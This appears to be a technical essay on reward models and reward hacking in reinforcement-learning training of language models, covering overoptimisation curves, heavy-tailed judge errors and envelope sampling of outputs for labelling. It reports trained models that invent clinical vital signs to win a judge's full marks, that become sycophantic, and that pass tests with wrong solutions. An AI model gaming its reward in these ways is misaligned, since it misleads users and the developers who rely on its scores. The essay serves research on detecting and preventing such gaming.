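DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version trained only with rules for correct answers and format, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024 over 10,400 training steps. That is about twenty times as many steps as in most of Cheng and colleagues' runs, so their stable results over about 500 steps do not contradict DeepSeek's experience at a larger scale.

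The run shows that a policy can learn to reason well without a learned reward, but not how well the same policy would have done with one. DeepSeek's researchers have trained models at a scale that few outsiders can reproduce, so their warning deserves some weight. But a company with a working method has little reason to keep improving the alternatives, and a failed attempt may be due to a poor reward model or a poor way of adding up its scores.

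DeepSeek did use reward models for general requests that no rule can judge. It added these preference-based rewards only for the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage, because longer training on them could lead to reward hacking. But those requests had no checked result to correct the learned score. The warning is also about learned rewards, not value models. DeepSeek left out the value model by choosing GRPO, which was designed to simplify PPO and reduce the resources it needs.

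Training on checked outcomes has remained the main approach. *Unleashing Implicit Rewards* credits it with much of the recent progress in mathematics and code.

### Agents and late outcomes

Step estimates should be more useful for AI agents, which may take hundreds of actions before a program can check the result. The same amount of computation then produces fewer checked results, and each result provides less information about any one action.

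Fresh rollouts also take more compute as solutions get longer. If the policy finishes a solution nine times from every step, the continuations together are about as long as 45 complete rollouts for a ten-step solution and 450 for a hundred-step one. VinePPO also has to restart the policy from the exact situation after each step. For a written solution, developers only have to give the policy the partial text again. But if an agent has edited files or sent an email, they can't restart it from the middle unless they have saved or simulated its whole environment.

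A learned estimate avoids both problems, so the case for value models and step rewards is stronger for agents than for short mathematics problems. *AgentRM* (2025) applies the same formula as PRIME to agents, using 16 recorded attempts at each task. Its reward model learns from the environment's measure of how much of the task the agent completed, which is more informative than pass or fail. *Implicit Turn-Wise Policy Optimization for Proactive User-LLM Interaction* (2026) studies multi-turn conversations. It warns that rewards for individual tokens often generalise poorly, so it assigns rewards to whole turns instead.

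A program can also check some of an agent's intermediate results without a learned model, for example by counting how many tests pass after each edit. Developers could use that count as the potential in a shaping reward.

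## How training pressure turns small errors into large ones

In one of Cheng and colleagues' runs, step scores worked well for about 270 training steps before the policy started to write only "Thank you." The reward model stayed the same throughout the run, but the policy's outputs changed. Early in training, the policy rarely wrote the outputs that the reward model overrated.

When a reward model is tested on ordinary outputs, a large error on a rare kind of output has little effect on the result. If training makes that kind of output common, as it did with solutions padded with empty steps, the test result is a poor guide to the reward model's accuracy on the trained policy's outputs. A surrogate endpoint validated for one class of drugs may similarly fail for another.

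### The exponential tilt

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting point. The usual penalty is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For a new policy μ and a starting policy π, it is

KL(μ ‖ π) = Σ_x μ(x) log[μ(x) / π(x)]

This is 0 when the policies are identical and never negative. With a reward f, training maximises

E_μ[f] − KL(μ ‖ π) / β

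where β is the optimisation pressure. A higher β means a weaker penalty.

Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, give a short proof of which policy does best. Define

π_f(x) = π(x) exp(βf(x)) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities sum to 1. Solving for f(x) gives [log π_f(x) − log π(x) + log Z] / β. When this replaces f in the objective, the log π terms cancel and leave

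[log Z − KL(μ ‖ π_f)] / β

Only the KL term depends on μ, and it is smallest when μ = π_f. The best policy is therefore an exponential tilt, which multiplies each output's starting probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales. Real training only approximates it, because it takes a limited number of steps on a limited sample of outputs.

If one output scores 1 point higher than another, the tilt multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^β, which is about 148 at β = 5 and 22,000 at β = 10.

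### A rare error that takes over

Dandapanthula and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a toy model. Suppose 99.9% of a policy's outputs are good, with a true reward of 0, and a judge correctly scores them 0. The other 0.1% are bad, with a true reward of −1, but the judge scores them +1. The judge therefore prefers bad outputs by a margin of 1, yet its mean squared error of 0.001 × 2² = 0.004 looks excellent.

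| Pressure β | Bad outputs after training | Judge's mean squared error on the trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.3% | 0.011 |
| 5 | 12.9% | 0.52 |
| 7 | 52.3% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 95.7% | 3.8 |

Rarity gives little protection against bad outputs. They reach half of the total at β = 6.9, and would have done so at β = 9.2 if they had been ten times rarer.

A simple check of correlation would expose this particular judge, because it gets the only difference between outputs backwards. But the same error can hide among many correct judgements. Suppose that almost half of a policy's outputs pass and score 1, almost half fail and score 0, and 0.1% fail but score 2. The correlation between score and result is 0.992. Training on the score has these effects:

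| Pressure β | Mean score | Pass rate | Overrated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.74 | 73% | 0.4% |
| 3 | 0.99 | 92% | 3.7% |
| 5 | 1.22 | 77% | 22.8% |
| 10 | 1.98 | 2% | 97.8% |

Up to about β = 3, training on the score nearly doubles the pass rate. Beyond that, the score keeps rising but the pass rate falls sharply.

### Overoptimisation curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models. Human judgements were too expensive for the number of measurements they needed, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true, or "gold", reward. They trained smaller reward models on its labels for pairs of answers, then optimised a policy against each smaller model and tracked the gold reward.

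They compared reinforcement learning with best-of-n sampling, which writes n answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. The gold reward closely followed

Best-of-n: d(a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: d(a − b × log d)

where a and b are constants that they fitted separately for each method. The gold reward peaks at d = a/(2b) for best-of-n and at d = exp(a/b − 1) for reinforcement learning. They chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to n = 60,000.

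Larger reward models and more training data generally led to higher gold rewards. A larger policy gained less from training, but its gold reward peaked at about the same distance from the initial policy. A KL penalty had the same effect as stopping early. It did not raise the gold reward at any given distance, although the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits methods that train directly on comparisons between answers, without a separate reward model.

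If a score is the true quality plus independent, normally distributed noise of equal variance, then on average half of any increase in the score is a real gain in quality, so optimising the score keeps improving quality. For quality to fall, the errors must have a different distribution or be related to quality.

### Heavy-tailed errors

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high score with almost no KL divergence from the starting policy, while performing no better than it. Errors are heavy-tailed if the chance of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of t.

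For example, suppose one output in t³ has an error above t. Errors above 1,000 then occur once in a billion outputs. If the policy raises that rate to one in a thousand, its average score rises by more than 1, with a KL divergence of only about 0.013. If it instead makes errors above a million occur once in a million outputs, the average score again rises by more than 1, but the KL divergence is only about 0.00003.

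If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the KL penalty raises the best policy's true quality without limit. The researchers tested two openly available reward models, and the scores looked mostly light-tailed. They also searched for text with unusually high scores. A policy that produced their highest-scoring text 1% of the time would raise its average score by only 0.026, with a KL divergence of 13.35.

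A bounded score cannot have heavy tails, so a reward model that outputs a probability of passing avoids this failure. It can still fail the way the judge in the first example does, since that judge's scores are also bounded: they are all 0 or 1.

A score's error can average zero at every level of quality and still not be independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a score with such an error that is noisy only for mediocre outputs. As selection for a high score becomes stricter, it increasingly picks mediocre outputs whose errors raised their scores over excellent outputs with accurate scores. They suspect that some dependence between error and quality caused the decline that Gao, Schulman and Hilton observed.

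### Proxies correlated under a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a useful score relative to a chosen reference policy. A score is an r-correlated proxy if its correlation r with the true reward is positive on the situations and actions that the reference policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the reference policy.

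In one simulation, self-driving cars share a road with human drivers. Average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as everyone drives normally. A policy trained on average speed learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. This sped up traffic on the motorway, but the cars on the ramps never reached their destinations.

They proved a lower limit on the true gain from any policy change. If σ_R and σ_M are the standard deviations of the true reward and the score under the reference policy, then

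true gain / σ_R ≥ [score gain / σ_M − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] / r

χ² is the chi-squared divergence, the new policy's average of μ(x)/π(x), minus 1. It penalises a large increase in a rare output much more heavily than KL does, because KL uses the logarithm of the same ratio.

In the example with a correlation of 0.992, training at β = 3 keeps the policy near its starting point, with a χ² of about 2. The formula then guarantees that the pass rate rises by at least 40 percentage points, and it rises by 42. Training at β = 10 moves the policy much further, to a χ² of about 955. With the same correlation, the formula no longer guarantees an improvement. It allows a fall of up to 48 points, and the pass rate falls by about that much.

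Laidlaw and colleagues compared two penalties in their experiments. The first, which is the usual one in language-model training, was on changes in the policy's choice of action in each situation. The second was on changes in how often the policy reached each situation and took each action there.

| Simulation | Reference policy | No penalty | KL penalty on choices | χ² penalty on situations and actions |
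|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic control | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin dosing (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |

The figures are true rewards, so higher is better. Small changes in choices can add up over many actions, so a policy can stay close to the reference in each choice and still reach a very different outcome. For example, slightly lower insulin doses eventually led to blood sugar far outside the healthy range. The two kinds of penalty are equivalent for a single written answer, but not for an agent whose actions have uncertain results.

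The table shows each penalty at its best strength, which the researchers found by measuring the true reward. Developers who can't measure the true reward would have to choose the strength from an estimate of r. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) builds on this framework with robust optimisation, which optimises for the worst case within a set of possibilities.

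### Choosing which outputs to label

A penalty limits how far the policy can exploit an error, but more labels might remove the error. *Chasing the Tail* (2026), cited by Dandapanthula and colleagues, focuses on the highest-scoring outputs, which the starting policy rarely produces. It uses examples from outside the policy to develop grading criteria for these outputs.

Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which outputs experts should label if they can label only a few. Let h be the true reward and r the judge after developers have corrected it with the labels. The regret is how much worse training on r turns out than training on h, with the KL penalty included. They prove that

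regret ≤ (β/2) × C × Var_ρ(h − r)

where ρ is the distribution from which developers draw outputs for labelling. The variance is the recalibration error, the error that remains on such outputs. (An error of the same size everywhere does not count, because the tilt ignores it.) C is the coverage factor. It is the largest ratio, over all outputs, of a trained policy's probability to ρ's, taking the worst case among policies trained on r, on h or on any mixture of the two.

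With the uncorrected judge from the first example, β = 10, and labels drawn from the starting policy, the error is only 0.004 but C is about 957. The bound is then 5 × 957 × 0.004, or about 19. The actual regret is 1.6, so the bound is loose, but it still shows the problem, which is that almost everything the trained policy writes comes from a region the labels hardly cover.

Envelope sampling chooses ρ to minimise the worst possible C. For each output, it finds the highest probability that training could give it under any reward reasonably close to the current judge. It then samples outputs in proportion to those probabilities. In practice, developers can train a policy on the current judge, sample from it, and keep a higher share of the outputs to which it assigns low probability. The samples include outputs that the judge may overrate, which the trained policy produces often, and outputs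 that it may underrate, which the policy now rarely produces.

In the first example, the envelope gives the good and bad outputs about equal probability. Eight samples from the starting policy have a 0.8% chance of including a bad output, compared with 99.6% for eight from the envelope. If there are K different bad outputs and each needs its own label, sampling from the envelope takes on the order of K log K labels. No other distribution can do much better, and sampling from the starting policy takes about a thousand times as many.

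The theory assumes that both the true reward and the corrected judge are close to the current judge. Developers usually cannot verify this.

### Invented vital signs and flattering answers

In the main experiment, a small language model wrote clinical notes from transcripts of doctors' appointments, and a second model judged how complete the notes were. In one transcript, the doctor said only that the vital signs looked normal. The note listed a blood pressure of 120/80, a heart rate of 72 and several other invented figures, and the judge gave it full marks.

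A stronger model, GPT-5.6 Terra, supplied the "true" ratings. For each method of choosing notes, another model saw eight rated notes and rewrote the judge's instructions. The researchers then trained the note-writer on the revised judge. Severe fabrication means at least three invented vital signs:

| Training updates | Quality, ordinary notes labelled | Quality, envelope notes labelled | Severe fabrication, ordinary | Severe fabrication, envelope |
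|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.651 | 0.651 | 1.6% | 1.6% |
| 32 | 0.663 | 0.659 | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 64 | 0.589 | 0.666 | 15.1% | 2.1% |
| 128 | 0.563 | 0.658 | 19.8% | 1.0% |

After 32 updates the two judges seemed equally good, so a short trial run would not have revealed the difference. After 128 updates, the gap in quality was 0.095 (95% interval 0.049 to 0.150). With envelope sampling, quality ended up almost where it had started, so the method prevented harm but produced no clear gain. An earlier version with other models showed the same pattern in a single run, where severe fabrication was 17.4% after labelling ordinary notes and 0.2% after labelling envelope notes.

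The second experiment tested sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users when they are wrong. A model chose between the right answer to a trivia question and a wrong answer that the user had suggested. It initially chose the wrong answer 3.1% of the time. The researchers told the judge to reward agreement and calculated the exponential tilt exactly instead of training the model. Under the uncorrected judge, the error rate rose to 6.4% at β = 1, 12.6% at β = 2, 37.7% at β = 4 and 89.5% at β = 8.

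At β = 4, 256 labels on answers sampled from the starting model reduced the error rate only to 33.5%, while 256 labels on answers sampled from the envelope reduced it to 2.1%. Labelling every possible answer to the 58 questions took about 450 draws from the envelope and more than 14,000 from the starting model.

A simpler method, labelling outputs from the policy trained on the uncorrected judge without the envelope's reweighting, did nearly as well in both experiments. It left a 4.8% error rate on the trivia questions. On the clinical notes it was at least as good as the envelope after 64 updates, with 1 severe fabrication in 192 notes compared with 4. The reweighting mattered more in simulations where the judge overrated some bad outputs much more than others. There, the trained policy wrote mostly the most overrated outputs, so the labels missed the rest.

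The clinical result also depends on a language model's ratings, since no physicians reviewed the notes. But both experiments support labelling the outputs that training will make common, rather than those that are common before training.

### How much a checked result limits the damage

When a program can check every rollout, developers don't have to ration labels this way. In the first example, 12.9% of the policy's outputs are bad at β = 5, so eight rollouts have a 67% chance of including at least one bad output. Developers can use the program's results to retrain the reward model before bad outputs become most of what the policy produces.

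Keeping the check in the reward is a more direct protection. If developers add a learned score M between 0 and 1 to the checked result, with a weight w below 1, every pass earns at least 1 and every failure at most w. The tilt therefore multiplies the odds of failure by at most

exp(−β(1 − w))

With β = 10 and w = 0.1, this is about 1/8,100. A policy that initially failed 99% of the time would fail at most 1.2% of the time, however bad the learned score. Higher pressure now reduces failures, whereas it increased them when the score was the whole reward.

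This result describes the ideal tilt, and real training may never come close to it on problems where every rollout fails.

### Outputs with the same verdict

For two outputs x and y that both pass, the check cancels out. The tilt multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by

exp(βw[M(x) − M(y)])

The learned score acts on these outputs with a pressure of βw. Suppose 0.1% of passing solutions reach the right answer through invented reasoning and score 1, while the other passing solutions score 0. With w = 0.1, the share of passing solutions with invented reasoning rises to only 0.3% at β = 10, but to 96% at β = 100. A small weight delays the problem but doesn't remove it, and the pass rate can't be used to detect it.

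In *Eat Your Precision*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions using rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good answer, with a language model checking which criteria each answer met. The share of criteria met soon levelled off, but the answers kept getting longer and less accurate. By the end, another language model chose the trained model's answers over the starting model's in only 10.6% of comparisons.

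The criteria mostly asked whether an answer contained certain content, so unnecessary or false statements did not lower its score. Ryu and colleagues split each answer into sentence-sized units and measured the share that were both necessary and correct. They combined this with the share of criteria met, using a weighted harmonic mean, which is low if either share is low. The model trained on the combined reward met about as many criteria, and its preference rate rose to 68.0%. The extra learned judgement helped because it covered something the checklist left out. However, this judgement was not very reliable, since the candidate graders agreed only moderately with stronger models about which statements were necessary.

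According to Ryu and colleagues, *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rubrics could favour trained answers that judges without a rubric considered worse overall, even when strong models verified the criteria.

### When the check is wrong

A check that accepts wrong answers has the same problem as the judge in the first example. Suppose that on a hard problem, 0.01% of a policy's solutions are right and another 0.1% are wrong but pass the tests. Training on the check alone at β = 10 raises the measured pass rate to 96%, but only 8.7% of the solutions are right, while 87.3% are wrong but pass.

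The check leaves ten false passes for every real one, and a learned score could lower or raise that ratio. With w = 0.5, the tilt reduces the ratio from 10 to 0.8 if the score rates real passes 0.5 higher than false ones, and increases it to 122 if the score rates false passes 0.5 higher. We cannot tell from the check which is happening, and a reward model trained only on the check's verdicts has learned to count false passes as successes.

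Finding false passes takes outside evidence, such as hidden tests or people reading solutions that passed. They can also be much easier to find after training than before. On the hard problem above, eight solutions from the starting policy would include a false pass less than 1% of the time, while eight from the trained policy would almost certainly include several.
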